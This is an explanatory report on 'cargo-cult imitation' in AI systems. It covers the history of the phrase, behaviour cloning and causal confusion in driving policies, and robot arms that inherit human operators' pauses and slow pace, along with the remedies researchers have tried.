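# Cargo-cult imitation: how AI systems copy incidental features of human examples

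## What cargo-cult imitation is and how to test for it

Cargo-cult imitation means reproducing a feature because the human examples had it, though it serves no purpose in the new setting. AI systems are prone to it because many learn from records of human activity, such as recordings of someone steering a robot arm, logs of human games, and code and documents from the internet. These records mix the actions that made the task succeed with pauses, habits, mistakes and allowances for human limits, usually without marking which is which. An incidental feature is one that did not contribute to an example's success, or that contributed only because a human was doing the task. A system that copies such features may produce work that looks competent but fails, or may inherit a limit that only humans have.

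### Where the phrase comes from

The physicist Richard Feynman made the phrase famous in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology. He described South Sea islanders who had watched aircraft bring in goods during the war. Afterwards they built runways, lit fires along them and put a man wearing wooden headphones in a hut, but no planes came. Feynman thought much research in psychology and education similarly followed the procedures of science but lacked what he called scientific integrity, which includes reporting everything that might make your own result invalid.

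The comparison was older than Feynman's speech. Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, found that historians of science had applied it to their own subject in 1961 and 1963. He suggests that Feynman may have drawn on a 1959 magazine article by the anthropologist Peter Worsley. The essay *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) instead suggests *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 film showing a plane and control towers made of bamboo, which played in Los Angeles two months before the speech. There is no direct proof for either suggestion.

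Programmers use the phrase differently. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, defines *cargo cult programming* as the ritual inclusion of code that serves "no real purpose". The programmer usually explains that the extra lines work around some old bug, which nobody ever properly understood. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* observes that this is close to the opposite of Feynman's meaning. The bad science Feynman described has no chance of working, whereas the programmer's code runs despite its useless lines. AI systems show both faults, producing some imitations that can't work and others that work but include useless features.

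Both uses also get the Melanesians wrong. Lindstrom's anthropological survey *Cargo cults* (2018) reports that the term first appeared in print in November 1945, as a slur in a colonial news magazine. Anthropologists then adopted it for a wide range of social movements. Typically a prophet promised that ancestors would send goods if the community lived in harmony and took up new or revived rituals. The "cargo" could be tinned food or money, but could also stand for moral renewal, respect, or an end to colonial rule. Reports of such movements go back to 1919, long before any wartime airstrip, and the believers expected ships more often than planes. Lindstrom reports that most anthropologists have since dropped the term as misleading, though a few defend it. This report uses it to describe a fault in learned behaviour, not to make a claim about Melanesia.

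### How a system learns from examples

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The most direct way to teach it is behaviour cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and each recording is a demonstration: several hundred frames, each pairing what the cameras and joint sensors registered with what the person did next. Training then adjusts a policy, the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, until it predicts the person's actions well. For policies that output probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the goal as making this sum as small as possible:

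−Σ log π(a | o)

Here o is an observation, a is the action the person took, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The sum runs over all recorded frames.

Language models are first trained the same way, on text instead of movements. Given the words so far, the model learns to assign a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that the human writer put next. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats this training as behaviour cloning of text.

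No term in the sum measures whether the ball reached the basket or the program ran. Predicting a habit that people show reliably lowers the error just as predicting a useful action does. In a recording at thirty frames a second, a second of dithering fills thirty frames, while closing the gripper may fill only a few.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. Behaviour cloning almost always produces some. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study of simulated driving, explains that training measures error in situations the expert reached, while in use the learner's own actions determine what comes next. A slightly crooked grasp, for example, leads to a view that no demonstration contained, so the next action is a little worse, and the errors compound. Features that always appeared together in the demonstrations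 may also appear separately in use. Which of them the policy relied on matters only when this happens.

Developers commonly check a policy by measuring its prediction error on demonstrations held out from training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared that error with the results of 930 real attempts at the ball task, using four policy designs on a cheap arm. Within each design, lower error went with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone did. Across designs, lower error went with less success. The policy with the lowest error, a version of the Diffusion Policy design, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

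Part of that reversal comes from the measurement. Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on its next 24 steps and the others on 50 or 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But the main failure was that the arm never left its resting position in 96% of that policy's attempts. The demonstrators had sat idle for a moment before their first movement, so the policy probably learned to hold still when the arm is at rest. It would then receive the same picture and hold still again. Held-out demonstrations could not have exposed this loop, because the person eventually moved in every one. When Cowling cut the idle start out of the training recordings, success in matched models rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

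Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its own actions, scored by a reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) writes the aim as maximising E[r(x, y)], the average reward r that a model's responses y receive on inputs x. The reward might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Resembling a human doesn't increase the reward unless the reward happens to depend on it. A reward is one form of outcome feedback, which is any signal of whether an output worked. Simulators and proof checkers also provide outcome feedback.

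Reinforcement learning puts pressure on useless features that lower the reward, but those that don't affect it can persist. In a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, which the same paper covers, the model writes responses, the trainer discards those that earned no reward, and the model learns to predict the rest token by token, including any pointless flourishes they contain. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that imitation favours surface memorisation and that reinforcement learning generalises better. That paper argues for its own reinforcement learning method, though, and a general tendency doesn't show what happened to any particular habit. Leading language models go through both kinds of training, so knowing that a model was trained on a great deal of human text isn't enough to determine where one of its quirks came from or whether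 the quirk is useless.

### Four kinds of copied feature

Some copied features never had a function for anyone. The superfluous lines in the Jargon File's definition are the standard case.

Other features were useful, but only to the human who set the example. Snopes, a site that looks into popular legends, has a story about a young woman who puts a dish rack over her thawing Thanksgiving turkey because her mother always did. Her mother used the rack to keep her cats off the turkey, but the daughter has no cats. Much of what people do at work is similarly suited to their own circumstances, since they get tired, have two hands and need time to react.

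A learner can also mistake a sign or an effect of the right action for its cause. *Cargo Cult Software Engineering* (McConnell, 2000) describes companies that notice the long hours at successful software firms and impose overtime on their own staff. People at the successful firms chose to stay late because they loved the work, and mandatory overtime does not produce that motivation. A driving program makes the same mistake if it brakes because the brake light is on, since braking is what turns the light on.

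Finally, a learner can reproduce the outward form of a method without the step that makes it work, which was Feynman's complaint. In a 1958 joke recorded by Snopes, a trainee electrician lands in hospital after splicing live wires while standing on one leg, as he had seen his chief do. The chief had been standing on a wooden leg, which insulated him. Putting his other foot down would not have helped the trainee, because he would still have lacked insulation. This kind of error is fixed by adding the missing part, rather than by removing something unnecessary, such as a useless line of code or the turkey's rack.

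Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. McConnell also describes firms that copy the documents and meetings of well-run organisations. These firms mistake the documents for a cause of success rather than a side effect, and they also copy the form of a process without its substance.

### Two tests

Lindstrom surveyed popular uses of "cargo cult" in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*. He found people using the term to criticize election campaigns, tourism and baseball pitching, and concluded that it could now mean almost anything a critic dislikes. The cases that follow are therefore judged by two tests, and a case has to pass both. The tests were devised for this report, and no field has adopted them as a standard.

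Cargo-cult imitation has to pass two tests. The copying test changes the feature in the examples or the prompt, and a case passes if the output changes with it. The function test removes the feature from the output, and a case passes if performance stays the same or improves. A feature that passes only the copying test may be ordinary learning, since people copy useful things too. One that passes only the function test is useless, but the system may have invented it.

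Feynman's address describes a precedent for the copying test. An experimenter wanted rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He made the doors look alike, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. They stopped being able to only when he set the corridor in sand, which changed how the floor sounded. By removing one clue at a time, he found that the rats were relying on that sound. Feynman credited the experiment to a "Mr Young", whom nobody could trace. *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story* concludes that the work was probably Quin Fischer Curtis's, in theses of 1931 and 1936. The copying test works the same way, except that the tester alters the example.

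The best-known everyday case is the pot roast story, which Snopes also classifies as a legend. A bride cuts the ends off a roast before cooking it because her mother always did. Someone asks the grandmother, who says her pan was too small. The copying test supposes that the grandmother had owned a bigger pan and left the meat whole. If the bride would then leave it whole too, she is copying. In the function test, the bride cooks an uncut roast in her own, larger pan to see whether it turns out worse.

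Cowling's robot experiment comes close to running both tests at once. With the idle start removed from the recordings, the share of attempts in which the arm never moved fell from 96% to 9%, so the stillness had come largely from the examples. The arm also succeeded more often, which shows that the stillness didn't help. Few cases are this clear. Retraining a large model on altered data is expensive, and outsiders generally cannot do it. They can only alter the prompt, which shows whether a model copies from the prompt but not what it picked up in training.

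Even a case that seems to pass may have another explanation, and three of them need checking each time.

The feature may still be useful. Perhaps a trimmed roast browns better, and the family kept the habit for that unstated reason. A function test detects only the benefits it measures, so it has to cover the conditions in which the feature might help, such as a rare fault that is caught by a line of code that otherwise seems to do nothing.

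A model may add a useless flourish because it was rewarded for doing so. Similarly, the bride might trim the joint of meat because her husband praises its neat, square shape, which has nothing to do with her grandmother. Users may ask for the flourish, or human or automatic graders may favor it. It still does nothing for the task, but the fault lies with the scoring, so cleaning up the human examples would not remove it.

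The system may also have lacked information it needed. A cook who doesn't know the size of the pan has good reason to trim the meat, and so does one who has been wrongly told that the pan is small. We can test this by supplying the missing fact. If the cook then leaves the meat whole, the trimming was a sensible guess. If she sees that the pan has room to spare and still trims the meat, the case for imitation is much stronger.

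## Driving programs that brake because the brake light is on

Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies an expert's action instead of what causes it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explained the idea with two imaginary driving programs. Both are neural networks of the same design, trained by behaviour cloning. One receives pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same pictures with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded braking well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light doesn't come on until the network brakes.

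De Haan and colleagues mostly call this "causal misidentification", which they define as cloned policies failing because they misidentify the causes of expert actions. The telltale symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses the dashboard light only as an illustration. Its experiments used five simulated tasks, none of which had such a light: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, the previous action was added to what the policy observed. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The paper then compares these policies with others that had the same design and demonstrations but weren't shown the previous action.

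The policies that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that couldn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action as a number on its screen predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy that didn't, but earned a lower score. This result nearly passes both the copying test and the function test, because adding the number to the examples changed how the policy played and leaving it out improved the results. But the researchers had added the number themselves, and the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments show that behaviour cloning can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often it does when trained on recordings of human drivers.

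### How a useless cue can be right 98% of the time

Suppose that in a recording of a drive, the driver starts or stops braking in 2% of frames. The brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" then predicts the driver's action correctly in 98% of frames. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is when the driver responds to something on the road.

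If the rule controls a car that starts with its brake off, the light is off, so the car doesn't brake, and the light stays off in the next frame. The car therefore never brakes, whatever is in front of it. On the recordings, the same rule recovers one frame after each mistake because the human driver's foot controls the light. When the rule controls the car, its own output determines whether the light is on, so nothing corrects its mistakes.

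A real learner may combine the brake light with other cues. Suppose the driver brakes in half of all frames, and the odds are 49 to 1 against braking when the light is off. If a pedestrian in plain view multiplies the odds of braking by 100, they become about 2 to 1 in favour, and the car stops. If a half-hidden pedestrian multiplies them by only 20, the car drives on. A program that relies partly on the brake light could therefore do well on easy tests and fail when the evidence from the road is weaker.

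### Causes and nuisance variables

De Haan and colleagues describe the observation at time t as a list of variables, X₁ to Xₙ. They call the variables that influence the expert's action A causes, and the rest, including the dashboard light, nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still predict the action because the past affects both. A driver who was braking a moment ago has turned the light on and is probably still braking. They therefore treat the previous observation and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even though neither causes the other.

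Behaviour cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of each action among recorded moments that look like X. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy instead needs p(A | do(X)), the probability that the expert would take each action if someone intervened to set X. In the toy example, the probability of braking given that the light is on is 0.98. If a mechanic wired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it and still brake half the time, so the probability under intervention is 0.5. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it observes, and only the probabilities under intervention still hold. De Haan and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, getting these interventional probabilities right requires the correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

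Recordings alone may not reveal that graph. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's action. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. Once they took the past into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determined the current state. With a standard method for finding causes in recorded data, they would have concluded that none of the three was a cause.

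### A driving result with and without history

For evidence from driving, de Haan and colleagues reprinted results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using a front camera view and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead picture also showed a trail of the car's past positions.

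| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the recorded actions, so the policy with history predicted them better. It drove worse, though, covering about half the distance before the game had to step in and colliding nearly twice as often. The collision counts varied widely between drives, but the same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues drew the overhead picture with north always at the top. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison because some of them are inconsistent. For example, 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would put interventions about 77 metres apart, not the reported 269.

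De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. That claim is too strong for one table, which shows only that the policy performed worse when given history. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, and neither team checked whether the policy was continuing its own past motion. The expert was also the game's navigation system, not a person.

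### Searching for the real causes

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one policy that can act on any subset of the variables, then find out which subset works. Each of the n variables is either a cause or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. With 30 variables that is about a billion, far too many to train a separate network for each.

They therefore write each graph as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network, f(X ⊙ G, G). The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in G blanks out the matching variable in X. Training repeatedly draws a new G at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables. Setting the brake light's entry to zero has the same effect as covering the dashboard.

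The next step is to choose G. One way is to run the mixture of policies, find the situations where different graphs lead to the most different actions, and ask the expert what to do there. The graph that best matches the expert's answers is then chosen. The other way is to run the policy for whole episodes under different graphs and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, and later trials favour the graphs with the highest estimated reward. This avoids trying every graph, but it assumes that the variables' contributions add up.

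When it used rewards, the method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and nearly matched the performance of an unconfused policy after tens of episodes. It matched the unconfused policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused one in Enduro. Expert queries also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games.

The method needs either an expert who can answer questions or a reward and a safe place to practise. The reward version is no longer pure imitation, since it uses outcome feedback to choose the policy. The method also needs observations that separate causes from nuisance variables. For the games, de Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the MountainCar variables together, the results got worse. They did not test the remedy on realistic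 driving, and Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues argued in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that it would be impractical there because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Copycats and cars that stay stopped

Engineers knew of this problem before it had this name. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo trained a driving network on about 60 days of human driving. Its input included a trail of the car's recent positions. They warned that such a network can "cheat" by extending the trail. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving by itself.

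To fix this, they deleted the past positions from a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the driver's behaviour from other inputs. They also left out recordings where the car stood still for a long time, much as Cowling later cut the idle start from the robot demonstrations. They then tested the finished network in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it was responding to the signs and vehicles. The tests are weaker evidence that the deletion helped, because every version they compared used it, and the finished network had also trained on artificial swerves and penalties for collisions.

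Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured a related failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car that has stopped at a red light stays stopped in nearly every recorded frame, so a policy that receives the car's speed as input may learn that a speed of zero means no throttle. They called this the inertia problem, and counted the episodes that failed after the car had sat for at least eight seconds without trying to move. The share of such episodes rose as they added training data, up to 100 hours, and most of the best driving results came from only 10 hours of data.

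They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the general pattern the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, if a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, a policy that always repeats the previous action gets every frame right except the one where the driver sets off. Wen and colleagues proposed that copycats appear when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the previous action from its observations. Two consecutive camera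 frames may be enough to work it out, even if the action itself isn't an input.

To test this, they trained policies on pairs of observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well a separate network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from, and in Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. So the clones had exaggerated the expert's repetitiveness, and the ones that exaggerated it more tended to perform worse. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

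To fix this, Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and train the policy to prevent that recovery. They also give the second network the correct current action, because current and previous braking share a good deal of useful information and the method should remove only what the previous action adds. The method improved performance without further questions to the expert or practice in the environment.

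*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) raises a serious objection to calling any of this a causal problem. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner can observe all the relevant variables, including the previous action, so there is no hidden confounder. Given unlimited recordings that cover every situation, and a flexible enough model, behaviour cloning would learn the expert's real rule. In the toy example, those recordings would include plenty of frames in which the light is off, a pedestrian is ahead and the driver is starting to brake. Spencer and colleagues see the failure as distribution shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its inputs.

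If Spencer and colleagues are right, broader data and a better model can sometimes solve the problem. They found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on several standard benchmarks. Codevilla and colleagues' results don't refute this, because 100 hours of mostly ordinary driving in one simulated town falls far short of covering every situation, but they do show that adding more of the same kind of data can make things worse. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a truly hidden cause would do damage even with unlimited data. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driver who reacts to a horn that the car's cameras can't record.

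On either account, the policy copies the driver's tendency to continue an action but not the reasons for starting or stopping it, which makes this cargo-cult imitation.

### From 2021 to the planners of 2026

Later methods differ mostly in where they get the information that recordings lack. Samsami and colleagues kept only the variables whose past values helped predict the car's future speed, which left two out of 128. In CARLA, this cut failures from inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The method assumes that the program observes everything that influences the speed. Pfrommer and colleagues varied the starting state of each demonstration and masked any variable that showed no sign of linking that state to the expert's actions. They tested this on two simple control tasks.

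Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, deal with hidden disturbances that affect both what the learner observes and what the expert does. Their method uses only the part of the current situation that older history can predict, because a recent disturbance cannot have affected earlier events. This works if disturbances fade after a known number of steps and their effect is added to the expert's action. They tested the method on a toy pricing problem and simulated robots, not cars.

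People can also tell the learner what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers put markers on the relevant objects and explain in words what they are doing, so that a robot learns to reach for the cup rather than the spot beside the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look.

A November 2026 example shows how easily the problem returns in a new design. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a small correcting network to a large robot model that they leave unchanged. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the one the large model proposed. If the small network also receives the proposed action as an input, which seems a natural choice, it can cancel that action exactly. It then has to learn the person's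 whole action from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to behaviour cloning from scratch, and more data doesn't remove the shortcut.

The researchers solve this problem by withholding the proposed action. With two hours of human data, the complete system raised success at plugging in a real connector from 10.0% to 53.3%. They still call this family of problems a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, because each case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

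Research on driving supports that view. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion as a persistent challenge and lists remedies ranging from ChauffeurNet's deletions to reinforcement learning in reconstructed street scenes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) identifies a shortcut in VAD, a well-known planner that turns camera images into a path for the car. VAD mixes the car's own motion into its representation of the scene early on, and the planner comes to rely too heavily on that motion.

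Common tests can miss this problem. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that the usual scores on recorded drives hardly change when researchers remove the planner's view of the road. The car's current motion is enough to predict most of what a human driver did next, so a good score doesn't show that a planner responds to the road at all.

A driver needs to know the car's speed to judge when to brake, so hiding the car's motion from the planner is not a complete solution. *S2Planner* (September 2026) still takes in speed, acceleration and past positions. Using these inputs doesn't mean it confuses causes with effects, but its benchmark is poorly suited to testing for that. The benchmark simulates one four-second plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so the planner has little chance to get caught in a feedback loop created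 by its own actions.

Planners in current research are therefore still vulnerable to this fault, and some show clear signs of it. None of these papers tests a commercial robotaxi, so they don't show whether cars now carrying passengers have it too.

Most planners learn to reproduce the whole path that a human driver took, including the driver's personal habits. *CausalDrive* (2026) splits that path into the driver's intention and the driver's style, and trains the planner on each separately.

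## Robot arms that repeat their teachers' pauses, pace and positions

Most robot arms trained by behaviour cloning learn from a person steering them by remote control. To some degree, the resulting policies also learn the operator's pauses and pace, and the positions the objects happened to be in. Researchers have measured how much each of these harms performance.

### Pauses

Operators often pause before a difficult movement, such as closing the gripper around a glass. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on recordings of these operators tend to stop in the same places, sometimes permanently. They call a policy idle when the arm's joints barely move for longer than a set time.

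Their main experiments used nine simulated tasks for a pair of arms, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a plate on a rack. People had recorded 214 to 616 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers ran each policy 1,000 times per task. The arms idled at some point in 84.9% of the main policy's failed episodes, compared with 22.3% of a diffusion policy's. These figures don't show that idling caused the failures, since an arm may also stop moving after it has failed, for example by knocking over a glass.

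A short pause by the operator can make a robot arm stop permanently, through the same kind of loop that probably held Cowling's arm at its starting position. Suppose the operator pauses for one second, which is 50 frames at the rate Chen and colleagues used, and all 50 frames look alike. Their main policy predicts the next 50 movements, carries out 20 of them, and then takes a new picture. Its training penalises each error in proportion to its size, so the best prediction is the median of what the operator did. For 30 of the 50 paused frames, the operator was still paused 20 steps later, so the median is to stay still. The arm holds its position for 20 steps, the new picture looks the same, and the policy makes the same prediction again.

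The measurements fit this account. In idle states, the policy's predicted actions varied only about a sixth as much as elsewhere, so it was repeating one ineffective action. An arm can also get stuck because its policy keeps switching between incompatible plans, but then its predicted actions would vary a lot.

The remedy is a nudge. When the arm has idled for too long, a program overrides the policy and sends this command instead:

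a = σ·s(now) + (1 − σ)·s(start)

Here s(now) stands for the arm's current joint positions and s(start) for its starting positions. The simulated tests set σ to 0.6, so the commanded position was 40% of the way back to the start. The policy then resumes from a slightly different position, where it may predict a movement instead of a pause. The method requires no retraining.

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points in simulation. Only the better tasks gained that much, and the average over all nine was 4.4 points. On a real robot, a three-fingered hand had to pick up a connector and plug it in. The program raised the arm by 5 centimetres whenever the arm idled, and the success rate rose by 15 to 35 points, depending on the connector. Each method had only 20 trials, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

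Idling passes the function test, since breaking it up improved results. It is less clear whether it passes the copying test. Chen and colleagues deleted small movements from the human recordings and also had the policy carry out 40 steps at a time instead of 20. Idling then appeared in only 3.5% of failures. Because they made both changes together, the longer runs alone could have got the arm moving again. In the example above, the operator has started moving again by the fortieth step in 40 of the 50 cases.

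Even after much tuning, policies trained without the small movements often succeeded less than the original. Operators pause where a task is difficult, and the tiny movements around a pause may line up the grasp. Cowling could safely cut the idle start from the ball recordings because nothing delicate happens before the first movement. Filtering pauses in the middle of a task requires more care. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, removed motionless stretches from a collection that came to about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations. Their filter checked both the arm's speed and the differences between successive images, and protected key events from deletion.

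Because pauses mark difficult moments, they can also help identify where a robot needs practice. After one policy had trained on 5,000 practice runs per task, another 250 runs with nudges improved it further, while another 250 ordinary runs added almost nothing. The improvement was greater when training also made the actions that had led to idling less likely.

A robot can also idle without having copied pauses from its teachers. The real robot idled in 90% of its failures, although its training data contained no pauses. It had imitated a million recordings of programs trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Chen and colleagues suggest that it stopped because the real world looked different from the simulator, or because its sensors could not distinguish nearly identical positions.

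### Pace

Operators also work slowly, because remote control responds with a delay and a cautious operator makes fewer mistakes. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, tested whether policies inherit this pace.

Guo and colleagues used recordings from robomimic, a public collection whose makers had labelled each operator by skill. They chose the two operators labelled "better" and the two labelled "worse". Each operator had recorded 50 demonstrations of placing a square nut on a rod in simulation, and the worse pair took 1.93 times as long on average. They trained policies on between 12 and 100 demonstrations from one pair or from a mixture, repeating the training up to 24 times with different random seeds. They then ran every policy from the same 100 starting situations for up to 200 seconds and noted when it first succeeded.

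In attempts that needed only one grasp, policies trained on the slower pair of operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to goal as policies trained on the faster pair. The ratio for the operators themselves was 1.74. The difference may be slightly larger for the policies, but the margins of error overlap. This is a good test of copying because the task, the robot and the training method stayed the same while the teachers changed. It doesn't isolate speed, though, since the slower operators were also less skilled.

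To separate slowness from poor technique, Guo and colleagues calculated a "data multiple". This is the number of demonstrations needed from one group, divided by the number needed from the other, for policies to reach the same success rate:

k = N(worse) / N(better)

They estimated k by plotting the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitting parallel lines for the two pairs. The horizontal distance between the lines is ln k. Under robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, k was 1.55, so about 62 demonstrations from the worse pair were as effective as 40 from the better pair. With a limit of 100 seconds, k fell to 1.11.

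Most of the gap on this task arose because policies trained on the slower pair finished late. With 100 demonstrations, these policies succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100, compared with 55% and 57% for policies trained on the faster pair. On a second task, moving a can between two bins, the extra time reduced the ratio between the two success rates only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference had some other cause.

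Mixing demonstrations from different operators hurt performance more than the operators' pace or skill would predict. If each demonstration were as useful in an evenly mixed set as in an unmixed one, the nut task would need 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55), or 1.22, times as many demonstrations from the mixed set as from the better pair of operators alone. It needed 13% more than that, and giving the policies extra time did not remove the penalty. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, less often than policies trained only on the worse pair. One possible explanation is that the operators had incompatible habits. With 40 demonstrations, even combining the two better operators gave lower success than learning from one of them.

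By speeding robots up, several groups have in effect tested whether the inherited slowness has a function. In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) started with the simplest method, which is to train a policy as usual and then skip some of the movements it predicts. The arm finished sooner but failed more often, partly because successive images differed more than they had in training, a problem known as distribution shift. Dropping frames from the demonstrations before training avoids that mismatch. But some of the operators' slowness had been useful, and when the researchers kept only every fourth frame, the arm often missed the cup it was meant to grasp or knocked a cup it was meant to push.

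One solution is to speed up only part of each demonstration. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, marks the stretches of video that need care. The training data then keep a larger share of the frames from those stretches than from the rest. Across five tasks on a real arm, the resulting policies were about 2.13 times as fast on average as policies trained on the original recordings, and 2.57 times as fast on the best task, with similar success rates. Inserting a plug took 19.3 seconds instead of 46.1, and the success rate rose from 53% to 63%.

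One task was to carry a tower of loose blocks in a straight line. Because the path was simple, an older method that estimated difficulty from the shape of the movement sped the robot up, and the tower fell. VOLT marked the stretch as needing care. On this task and two others, the robot still ran the careful stretches at twice the operator's speed and the rest at four times. The operators had therefore moved more slowly than the robot needed to, even where they had reason to be careful.

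*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) sets the speed of each short window of a demonstration to normal, 1.5 times or double. A language model picks the speed based on the scene and a calculation of what each option would remove from the training data. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the average successful attempt took 96 steps instead of 151, while the success rate fell from 97.45% to 92.45%. Doubling the speed everywhere saved hardly any more steps and cut the success rate to 84.55%. On a real arm, stacking cups took 21.4 seconds instead of 41.6, with one fewer success in 32 trials.

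Those times leave out failed attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate the total steps per success, including steps from failed attempts, each counted at the full time limit. On this measure their policy was 1.26 times as fast as the original in the standard simulated tasks, but only 1.02 times as fast in a harder set of kitchen tasks. They also adapted VOLT to their own robot model. VOLT's successful attempts were the quickest, at 87.3 steps, but it succeeded only 78.95% of the time, and with failures counted it was slower than the unaccelerated policy. VOLT's good results on its makers' robot evidently don't carry over to every model. The human pace wastes some time but also leaves room for error.

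In *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a person teach the pace separately. When they ran a shirt-folding policy at up to three times its normal speed, the extra failures clustered at a few moments, especially when folding the sleeves. Most of the motion still worked at three or even four times the original speed. So they gave an operator a throttle to speed the robot up when all was going well and slow it down when a failure seemed likely. After each day, a small model learned those choices, and the robot started the next day at the new, faster pace.

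Yang and colleagues also corrected for delays in the equipment, including an arm that followed its commands about 150 milliseconds late. The finished system folded shirts and fitted circuit boards into housings at close to the speed of a person working comfortably. One step of the circuit-board task had a clearance of about 0.2 millimetres. The person had to use the same kind of grips as the robot, so the result doesn't mean robots match unrestricted human hands.

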